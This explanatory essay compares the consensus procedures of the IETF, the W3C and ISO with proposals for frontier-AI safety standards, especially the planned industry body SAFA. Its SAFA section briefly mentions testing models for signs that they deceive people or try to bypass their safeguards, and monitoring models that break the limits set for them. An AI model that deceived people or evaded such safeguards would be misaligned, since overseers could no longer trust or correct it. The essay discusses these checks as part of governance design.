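# How early technical governance bodies lock in norms for a new technology: the IETF, the W3C and safety standards for frontier AI

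## How the IETF and the W3C decide

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write many of the technical rules for the internet and the web. The IETF looks after protocols that carry data between computers, such as TCP/IP. The W3C looks after much of what a browser does with a page, such as the style sheets that lay it out. Both bodies started while their technology was young, and both decide by consensus, with no government power behind them. They are therefore natural precedents for people debating safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For instance, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the IETF with the small group of companies and individuals who control the protocols that connect AI agents to outside tools.

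A standard is a published, agreed way of building, testing or managing something. Following one, including those of the IETF and the W3C, is normally voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft consolidation of the IETF's rules, describes an internet of independent networks that works through "voluntary adherence to open protocols and procedures". The IETF does label some specifications "required", but this only means that a product without them does not conform, and nobody fines its maker. Makers are under pressure to comply because their products have to work with other firms' products. A router that departs from what all the other routers do, for example, stops working with them.

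W3C members take on slightly more obligations than IETF participants. Their membership agreement binds them to the consortium's procedures, and firms that join a working group commit to license relevant patents royalty-free. They still do not have to implement what the group publishes.

### How a document becomes an IETF standard

The IETF came out of the research community around ARPANET, the US Defense Department network that preceded the internet, and became a separate engineering task force in January 1986. It has no members, and people take part as individuals. Anyone can join a mailing list or register for a meeting, and governments have no reserved seats. Its July meeting in Vienna had 1,224 people on site and 555 online (IETF, 2026).

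Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, laid down the procedure. The 2026 draft folds three decades of amendments into it, and its editors were still working through comments in July. The path runs like this:

1. Someone posts an Internet-Draft, a working text with no official standing. A draft that nobody changes for six months expires.
2. A working group, which the leadership has chartered to deal with a particular problem, takes up the draft and argues about it. The argument can start in a meeting room, but final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who could not travel can see them. The group's chair judges when it has reached rough consensus.
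3. The group recommends the text to its Area Director, who oversees a technical field such as routing or security. The Area Directors and the IETF chair together make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG).
4. The IESG announces a last call to the whole IETF. Anyone may comment, for at least two weeks, or four if the text did not come from a working group.
5. The IESG approves the text, refuses it or sends it back. The working group's recommendation does not bind it.
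6. An editor publishes the approved text as a Request for Comments (RFC), part of a numbered series older than the IETF itself.

A new IETF standard starts as a Proposed Standard, which usually doesn't require a working implementation, though having one helps. Some are later promoted to full Internet Standard, which takes at least six months and requires at least two independent, widely used implementations that work together.

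Two of these steps depend on judgement, since the chair has to assess the group's views and the IESG has to assess the text. Under the IETF rules, there is "no algorithmic guarantee" that a specification meeting the criteria will advance. Appeals provide a check on this discretion. Anyone, whether or not they took part in the working group, can complain that it ignored their views or made a technical mistake serious enough to put the product at risk. The complaint goes first to the chair, then to the Area Director, then to the full IESG and last to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that looks after the internet's overall design. The IAB's decision on technical merit is final. If the IESG broke procedure, the IAB can annul its decision but cannot replace it. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent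 organisation.

An appellant has two months to start an appeal, and the people who answer it must do so within a "reasonable" time. The rules deliberately set no fixed deadline for the answer, to leave room for real agreement. People still use the process, and the IETF chair's report in July 2026 listed five appeals since the previous meeting. In one, the complainant alleged that working group chairs had falsely claimed consensus for a document on digital signatures in TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections.

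### Rough consensus and the hum

A complaint of that kind is hard to settle by counting, because rough consensus has no numerical threshold. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick 2014, RFC 7282) gives the fullest account of what the term means. It states principles without changing any rule, and Resnick concedes that much IETF practice falls short of them. Older IETF guidelines were closer to head-counting. A 1994 text let the "dominant view" of a group prevail, and its 1998 successor added that 51% was too little for rough consensus and 99% was more than enough. Resnick thinks groups should not judge consensus by percentages at all.

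Suppose a working group has to choose between two data formats, A and B. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, and several people object. Even more object to B, so the group seems stuck. Resnick argues that the chair asked the wrong question, because every engineering choice displeases somebody. The chair should ask who cannot live with A, and why. Some objections will be matters of taste, but others will point to a defect, which the group then has to fix unless it can explain why a fix isn't worthwhile. The group has consensus if the objector accepts the explanation, and rough consensus, which is enough for work to continue, if the objector has had a real answer and still disagrees.

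So a group may dismiss an objection only after considering it, even if the person who raised it has tired of arguing and given up. Resnick also rules out horse-trading, in which two camps each drop their objection to the other's proposal so that both proposals go into the standard. This looks like agreement but leaves two known problems in the standard.

In an IETF meeting, a chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands. The chair uses the hum to decide where to begin the discussion. If one option clearly has more support, the chair can ask its critics to explain what is wrong with it. Volume matters too, since a few loud hums for A and many half-hearted ones for B may mean that some people see serious problems with B. Resnick admits that a show of hands could do all of this, but it tempts people to count votes, and the IETF has no members, so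 nobody can say who has a vote. Humming is also imperfect, because some people hum louder than others and the wording or even the order of the questions can change the result.

Resnick then tests the idea with two extreme, invented cases. In the first, a hundred people in a working group want to publish a protocol, and five object that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down when traffic builds up. Nobody answers them. When the chair asks for final comments, a hundred people reply that the document is ready. Resnick argues that the group doesn't have even rough consensus, because nobody has addressed the congestion problem.

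Resnick would let a chair declare rough consensus with five people for a design and a hundred against it, in a case like the following. Suppose half a dozen experts have done all the work on a protocol, and one of them wants to swap in a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on that expert's own hardware. The other five reply that the existing algorithm is familiar, widely used and perfectly adequate on the same hardware, so a change would add risk for little gain. The objector then recruits a hundred people, most of them colleagues and some of them from sales and marketing, to post messages of support. The chair writes to each one asking whether they have any new information, and none of them replies.

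The rule is attractive because a company cannot win by sending more staff. But it relies heavily on the chair, who must judge whether an objection has been answered, sometimes against the view of most of the room. Resnick calls the second case probably the hardest call a chair can face and expects that an appeals body would find it incredibly difficult to sort out. Both cases are also about engineering, which matters because a competent chair can find out whether a protocol slows down under load. The same chair would have much less to check if the objection were that a product exposes the public to too much risk.

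### The revolt of 1992 and the random draw

The IETF took its present shape after a dispute over who had final authority over standards. In the early 1990s that authority belonged to the IAB, which wanted to replace the internet's addressing system quickly because the network was outgrowing it. In June 1992, after meeting in Kobe, the board announced that it would build the next version of the Internet Protocol on a protocol from OSI, the rival suite that TCP/IP was then displacing. IETF participants were furious because a board they had no say in choosing had bypassed the working groups and picked a competitor's technology.

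At the IETF's next meeting, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July, the board backed down. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had once chaired the board, gave the talk that the IETF's creed comes from. "We reject: kings, presidents and voting", he said, and offered "rough consensus and running code" instead. Running code means working software, and the IETF gives more weight to a design that someone has built and tried than to one that exists only on paper.

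A reform group then moved the power to approve standards from the IAB to the IESG, leaving the IAB with appeals and architectural advice. The group also changed how members of both bodies are chosen. The IETF has no membership roll and so could not hold elections. Instead, it uses a nominating committee whose voting members it picks at random.

Under the current rules, which date from 2020, the committee's ten voting members are drawn by lot from a pool of volunteers. Volunteers must have participated recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. Sitting members of the IESG and the IAB may not volunteer, and no more than two of the ten may share an employer. The organisers announce the method of the draw beforehand and use public random numbers, such as lottery results, so that anyone can rerun it and check the names. The committee then interviews candidates, collects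 confidential comments from the community and puts forward one name for each open seat. The IAB must confirm the choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the IAB. Terms usually last two years, with about half the seats open each year.

The lottery makes the committee hard to pack, but it doesn't affect who volunteers. If a few large employers supply much of the pool, they will also supply much of the committee, up to the limit of two members each.

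### The W3C: members, charters and stages

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C at MIT in 1994. Unlike the IETF, it has paying members. Any organisation can join, and each member names a representative to the Advisory Committee, which reviews the consortium's main decisions. A staff known as the Team runs the process. People outside the membership can join the technical work as Invited Experts.

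Work begins with a charter that fixes a working group's scope and lifetime. The Team drafts it and the members review it. Since the current Process Document (W3C, 2025) took effect on 18 August 2025, an open period of "charter refinement" has come before the members' review. In the talk *Process 2025*, Daoust (2025), the staff member in charge of the process, explained that the Team wants to avoid "bad surprises", where everyone agrees until a late comment stalls the whole thing.

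The group then publishes a First Public Working Draft and revises it in public. When the text is fairly settled, it becomes a Candidate Recommendation, and the group has to show that outsiders have reviewed it and that it works in real software. The finished standard is called a Recommendation. The 2025 revision dropped a stage between these two, the Proposed Recommendation, and moved the Advisory Committee's review from there to the Candidate Recommendation stage.

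Inside a group, the W3C's definition of consensus looks stricter than the IETF's, but in practice it works out close to rough consensus. W3C (2023), the version of the Process Document that the 2025 revision amended, defines consensus as support from a substantial number of people with no sustained objection from anybody. If even one person sustains an objection, the group is in "dissent". The chair may still record a decision after concluding that the group has fairly considered the dissenters' concerns, so a participant cannot veto a proposal by saying that they cannot live with it. The chair should also prefer the proposal that provokes the weakest objections to one that a large majority supports and a few people strongly oppose. Groups vote only as a last resort to break a deadlock, and each organisation then has one vote however many employees it sends.

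Anyone, member or not, can challenge almost any decision made under the W3C's process by filing a formal objection, a recorded dissent that the W3C must consider and rule on. The objector must state the grounds and should suggest a change that would resolve the matter. When the Advisory Committee reviews a charter or a standard, a formal objection is the only way to register dissent.

### From the Director to the Council

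For most of the W3C's history, these objections went to its Director, Berners-Lee, who weighed them and could approve a standard in spite of them. An internal W3C review described the post of Director as "the highest power".

The members' only recourse was to appeal. A representative has three weeks after a decision to request an appeal, and if 5% of the Advisory Committee supports the request within a week of the announcement, the whole committee votes on whether to let the decision stand. For two decades no one appealed. Singer (2016), of Apple, wrote on a W3C mailing list, "Not that appeals ever happen, mind you". The first appeal came the following year, over Encrypted Media Extensions, the standard for playing copy-protected video in a browser.

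Until January 2023, the W3C was an arrangement between MIT and a few partner institutions abroad, with no legal status of its own. It then became a public-interest non-profit organisation (W3C, 2023), and the same year it removed the Director's role from its rules. It had to decide who would settle objections instead. In answers to members, W3C (2023) explained why it had rejected several options. It doubted that one person would have the ability and respect a new Director would need, now that its work covered so much more ground. A purely technical arbiter would be unsuitable because objections are rarely only technical. The staff lacked Berners-Lee's legitimacy and might favour decisions that protected the consortium's funding. A members' vote on every objection would turn each one into a political campaign.

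The W3C chose a Council made up of the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group and the chief executive, 21 people at the time of the change. W3C members elect the Advisory Board, which looks after the process, and most of the Technical Architecture Group. A new Council forms for each disputed decision. The Team first tries to mediate, and if that fails it must start forming a Council within 90 days of the objection. The Council deliberates in private and aims for unanimity, but can decide by majority vote if it doesn't reach it. If two Council members share an affiliation and vote the same way, their ballots count as one. The Council publishes a report with its reasons and any minority opinion, without revealing who took which side. W3C members can appeal the result.

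The W3C Council has no automatic recusal. The W3C argued that voluntary recusal mostly removes scrupulous people, and that nobody could draw a workable line around the "involved parties" in a large company. Removing everyone with a hint of bias would probably also remove everyone who knew the subject. Instead, the prospective members vote on whether to dismiss any of them from a particular case. The W3C reported that members with a stake in its trial Councils had been deliberately deferential. This is the W3C's assessment of itself, but the reasoning about expertise would apply to any field in which most experts work for interested firms.

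Objectors seldom win at the W3C, whose index of Council reports lists ten completed cases under the formal process. Councils overruled objections in five cases and upheld one, about retiring a standard for making phones vibrate. In three others, the prospective members unanimously adopted the Team's recommendation without a full hearing, and in the last they delegated the decision to the chief executive. Ten cases are too few to tell whether the Council is harder on objectors than the Director was, and objections settled by mediation never reach it.

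PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025), a trade-press article, gives the most detailed account of how the 2025 revision changed these procedures. The shortcut no longer needs every prospective Council member to vote in favour; 80% is enough if nobody votes against. Appeals became harder to win on a low turnout. An appeal now fails if fewer than 5% of representatives vote. It needs more than three to one in favour when turnout is between 5% and 15%, more than two to one between 15% and 20%, and a simple majority above that. Berners-Lee keeps a life seat on the Technical Architecture Group but does not sit on Councils.

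The W3C also considered borrowing the IETF's lottery. In an early draft of the new rules, a nominating committee drawn mostly at random from working group chairs would choose some members of the Technical Architecture Group. The group found the scheme too complicated. The Team now makes those appointments, subject to approval by two-thirds of both elected bodies.

### How ISO defines consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, gives "consensus" a third meaning. It defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. All three bodies agree that consensus need not mean unanimity.

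The IETF, the W3C and ISO differ over whose objection counts. Resnick would have an IETF chair look only at the argument, even if it comes from one person who then disappears. The W3C counts a sustained objection from anybody as dissent but lets the chair proceed anyway. ISO's definition depends on how important the objecting interest is, so somebody has to decide which interests are important. ISO also votes, which the IETF refuses to do. A draft international standard passes when two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. An engineer at a small firm who has found a real flaw can hold up an IETF document by describing the flaw on a mailing list, but at ISO would need a national body to carry the objection into the ballot.

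## Who is writing safety standards for frontier AI

Companies, standards committees and governments each write some of the safety standards for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to add a new organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Safety standards are meant to limit harm to other people, whereas most IETF and W3C standards help products work together. AI developers need interoperability standards too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the fintech company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation to develop them for AI agents (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Block Form Agentic AI Foundation*).

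### From a July proposal to an industry plan

In June 2026 the US government had no settled way to check a frontier model before its release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised firms to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

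That same month, officials went beyond a voluntary framework and put export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes two and a half weeks of negotiation over their return, with no established rules. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

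In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is a self-regulatory body, meaning that the industry writes and polices its own rules through it.

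The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each, and any model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test each model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards.

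Hassabis expected the tests to change often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later build its own and keep them private so that nobody could tune a model to pass. Once the procedure was shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that the system should ideally be running before the end of the year.

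Other technology executives liked the idea, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026) and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a release.

The White House was already reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. By August officials were circulating a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator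 Stalls*.

One obstacle was opposition from other technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to Trump in mid-August. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, writes that two options remained by early September: a FINRA-style body funded by the firms it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

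Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile begun their own talks, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane presented these standards as an addition to mandatory federal rules, which OpenAI says it also wants. Six days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

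The name SAFA became public on 24 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Li's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

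OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint effort. The details of its name, timetable and design come only from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the companies could still change any of them. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

### What SAFA would do and what remains open

According to Li, the working group has four tasks in mind for SAFA:

- support outside testing of models before developers deploy them;
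- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the voluntary safety promises that developers have already made into specific practices;
- set qualifications for independent auditors and certify the ones who meet them.

OpenAI's emphasis was slightly different. Lehane thought the most urgent need was a standard for monitoring, in which developers watch what their models do, including inside the company, and catch them when they break the limits people have set. Monitoring isn't one of the four tasks, though it may end up being covered within them.

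The group has also discussed who might run SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, until recently an AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, formerly Joe Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, is a possible scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the kind of standing the companies want for SAFA than of who will lead it.

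The companies have left much else undecided, including who may join and on what terms. They expect SAFA to set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, as Hassabis proposed, and they expect Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round. A developer could therefore later be subject to a standard it did not help write. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has already accused the big US companies of forming a "cartel".

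A benchmark threshold would also set SAFA apart from existing law. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A compute threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but it misses a model that becomes dangerous through better training methods rather than more computing power. A benchmark would catch that model, but only after someone has built and tested it. These definitions could easily classify the same model differently.

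The working group also has not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want SAFA to add its own tests. They have not agreed on how the two would divide the work.

Whoever tests the models will need access to them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. They were writing in July about a FINRA-style body with federal backing, but the problem would be at least as bad without it. They propose putting money and access into the same multi-year agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. They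 would also extend access to models that a developer uses internally and never releases, which a check 30 days before release would miss.

Nguyen and colleagues raise a harder problem about measurement. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, published results rarely state their uncertainty, and a certificate describes a model that the developer may change the next day. They would therefore certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a particular score. The IETF has an easier task because it can check whether two independent implementations of a protocol work together, and the answer is usually clear. Nobody has an equally good way to check whether a safety test has detected the danger it was designed to detect.

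Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not said what powers SAFA would have. In Hassabis's version, the voluntary stage was a trial run for a legal requirement, which only a government can impose. SAFA on its own could at most refuse to certify a model or expel a member. A model that skips a safety test works just as well for its customers, unlike a router that ignores the internet's protocols.

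In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers cannot by themselves change what companies do. Bogen wants someone to be responsible for fixing the faults that testers find, and a channel for telling affected outsiders when a model fails. Two of SAFA's planned tasks, incident reporting and auditor certification, would help with informing outsiders but do little to make anyone responsible for fixing faults.

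### The other rule-writers

SAFA would join at least seven other sources of rules. Some are organisations and some are documents, so "who sits in it" here means whoever controls the text.

| Source of rules | Who sits in it | How it decides | What makes its output bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Through a board of member firms | Only the members' willingness |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department staff | As a government office | Nothing directly; developers cooperate by agreement |
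| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies and the experts they send | Consensus, then national ballots | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies and their experts | Consensus, then a weighted national vote | Following a standard that the EU has formally cited counts as evidence of compliance with the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, who took comments from firms and others | The experts settled the text; EU authorities endorsed it | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are not |
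| California's SB 53 | The state legislature and governor | Majority vote and signature | State law, with fines |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | One company each | The company's management | The company's word, plus SB 53 where it applies |

Only SC 42 and JTC 21 use consensus as their formal rule, and both work through national delegations. None of the seven combines open individual participation with rough consensus. The IETF and the W3C are therefore a better guide to how SAFA might be built than to how most AI rules are written today. SAFA's membership is undecided, and its decision rule presumably is too.

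The Frontier Model Forum is the organisation most similar to SAFA. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2023, with safety standards as part of its purpose. Members also use it to share information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were using it to detect Chinese competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. SAFA could go further by testing models itself, if the working group decides that it should. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up another organisation.

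CAISI is part of the government but does not regulate. Its usefulness depends on whether developers give it access and whether it can keep up with them. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. The pressure on OpenAI came from the export controls that had just hit Anthropic, so the episode could make CAISI look stronger than it is. Neither company had broken a published safety standard.

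The two formal committees are still at an early stage in their work on frontier models. SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and JTC 21 is its counterpart at two of Europe's official standards organisations. James Gealy, an engineer at the non-profit SaferAI, edits documents in both. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) lists an SC 42 document on benchmarking language models and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses), and a new project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. The new project is a preliminary work item, which means the committee has not yet formally agreed to write a standard. In JTC 21, Gealy co-edits a standard on managing AI risk.

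JTC 21's standards are voluntary, but a finished one could give the firms that follow it a legal advantage. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act. A firm that complies in some other way has to make the case itself. Most of JTC 21's work concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and covers frontier models only in part.

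The EU relies mainly on the Code of Practice for frontier models. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which also apply to developers that refuse to sign. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that enforcement for new models had in principle begun on 2 August but would be gradual, because companies cannot change their practices immediately.

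California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves developers to decide which tests to run and what results are good enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get powers to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Australia plans a more direct approach, with a regulator to enforce legislated standards on every frontier company operating there, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

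SB 53 therefore builds on documents that developers were already writing. At least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year (MLex, *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows*, 2025). In these frameworks, a company typically describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds that they agree on some points and differ on others. A company can change its own framework at any time without asking anyone who relies on it.

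Those rewrites matter more under the California law, which requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the company chooses which standards to use and how closely to follow them.

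This could allow the state to enforce rules written by a private body like SAFA. If SAFA published a rule for testing models before release and OpenAI wrote it into its framework, California could fine OpenAI for skipping the test, although SAFA itself has no power to fine anyone. OpenAI could later remove the rule, but it would have to publish the change and justify it. SB 53 also does not assign anyone to decide when the industry has reached a consensus on best practice, and a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have an obvious claim to that role.

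## The case for open consensus bodies

Mueller and Yoo (2025), legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that most of the detailed rules for AI should come from voluntary standards that companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups write by consensus. They disagree with the many people who would rather leave best practice to a legislature or a regulator than to a private body.

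They don't present such standards as ideal. An ideal system would be accountable to voters, well informed, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, and they doubt that any system can be all of these at once. Public consultation takes time, for example, and the people who understand the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. The economist Harold Demsetz wrote about the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that nobody could build.

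Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with regulation as governments practise it, chiefly the EU's AI Act and the AI laws of US states. They think detailed specifications for AI are inevitable, because auditors and courts need criteria to apply, so the remaining question is who writes them. For reasons of space, they mostly leave out mixed arrangements, in which a private body writes a standard and the law gives it force. This omission matters because the AI Act and SB 53 both work partly that way.

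### Four advantages and their price

The first claimed advantage is decentralisation. When a regulator prescribes a technical design, every firm has to use it, flaws included, until the regulator changes its mind. Firms can reject a voluntary standard in favour of a better one. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had a longer range and moved data faster. Standards bodies compete for participants too. Berners-Lee and several browser developers set up the W3C after tiring of the IETF's slow pace and its "endless philosophical rat holes".

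A regulator could allow some of this freedom by setting a target and letting firms choose how to meet it, as limits on air pollution do. Mueller and Yoo doubt that anyone can measure AI's risks well enough for that, and they worry that vague targets would deter small firms, which can't afford specialists to work out how to comply. But SAFA plans to rely on benchmarks, so it would have the same problem measuring risk.

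A drawback of decentralisation is that firms can ignore a standard that costs them money. A standard that reduces algorithmic discrimination, for example, may do little for a company's profits, at least in the short term. Companies might also move to whichever body writes the weakest rules. Mueller and Yoo accept these problems but think companies have other reasons to adopt strong standards. Governments may regulate if voluntary efforts look inadequate. People can already sue a company whose carelessness with AI injures them, and a court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. A company that chose a weak industry standard over a stricter one from a more open body would also risk a public backlash.

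The fear of regulation probably matters most. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a joint body while the White House was considering a regulator, which lends this view some support. But the threat of regulation works only if officials can tell when a voluntary scheme is failing, which takes some of the expertise that Mueller and Yoo think governments lack.

The second advantage of open consensus bodies is expertise. A new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which government agencies can't easily match. Even if an agency hired a handful of generalists, they would know little about fields such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. People who build and deploy AI systems see the failures first. Firms are also more likely to take a rule seriously if they helped to write it. Mueller and Yoo want outsiders to take part too, because choices that look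 technical often contain value judgements. For example, whoever designs a benchmark for bias has to decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable.

But companies can use the same knowledge to tilt a standard in their own favour without other participants noticing. Large firms employ people who work only on standards, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies lobby governments just as hard, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. They add that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers keep one another in check because they want different things. They also suggest safeguards, such as requiring consensus within each group of participants. Rival interests are less reassuring in SAFA, whose three founders all build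 frontier models, than they would be in a body that all these firms could join.

Mueller and Yoo argue that regulators are slow because they have to consult, analyse and clear drafts with other agencies, and because they often hear of technical advances late. The EU had spent over a year on an AI Act for single-purpose systems when ChatGPT came out and lawmakers had to rework it. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) report in *Repurposing the Wheel* that a new rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, can take 10 to 12 years.

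Mueller and Yoo also think legal thresholds based on computing power go out of date too quickly. Their example is the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training compute. California's lawmakers still used the same threshold in SB 53.

Standards bodies can also move too fast. If they write a standard before anyone knows what works, firms may ignore it, or adopt it and feel safer than they are. Majority votes save time but alienate the losing side, and short comment periods save time but shut out people who have no staff to respond. Letting everybody in slows the process. Mueller and Yoo think careful design can balance speed and participation, though they don't say how.

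Mueller and Yoo's last argument is that standards cross borders more easily than laws. A national law normally applies only in its own country, whereas companies anywhere can adopt the same standard and build one product for many markets. They concede that harmonising laws by treaty would arguably work better, but talks on privacy and data flows have stalled for years. They also concede that AI needs global agreement less than the internet does, because a system built to one country's rules doesn't break systems elsewhere.

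Governments can interfere with private bodies too. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report on a leadership election at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. A Huawei candidate was running, and representatives of other Chinese companies reportedly had to record proof that they had voted as instructed. Mueller and Yoo expect such pressure to be worse in a body that governments formally control.

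They prefer private standards, but they criticise ISO for admitting independent experts only through national bodies and for charging for most of its finished documents. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, costs 199 Swiss francs. ISO worked in much the same way in the late 1970s, when it set out to standardise computer networks.

### How OSI lost to TCP/IP

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces that project to a quarrel between computer engineers and telephone companies over how to send data in packets. The computer engineers favoured datagrams, packets that travel separately with no connection set up in advance. The telephone companies and IBM preferred virtual circuits, which work more like a phone call. In 1975 an international group chaired by Vint Cerf proposed a datagram design to the CCITT, the telephone industry's standards committee, which rejected it as too risky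 and untested. Cerf resigned as chair and joined ARPA, the US defence research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to ISO. In 1977 it set up a committee to write a complete set of network standards, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The chairman, Charles Bachman, divided the job into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on each. Every standard had to go through three drafts, and national delegations negotiated the documents, trying to agree on a complete design before anyone had built it.

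Purvy (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes an account of these meetings by John Day, a US delegate. A working group worked hard to reach unanimity, then two broader committees reviewed the result and national bodies voted on it. Meetings sometimes ran until four in the morning. Day compares the process to representative democracy, which is slow on purpose.

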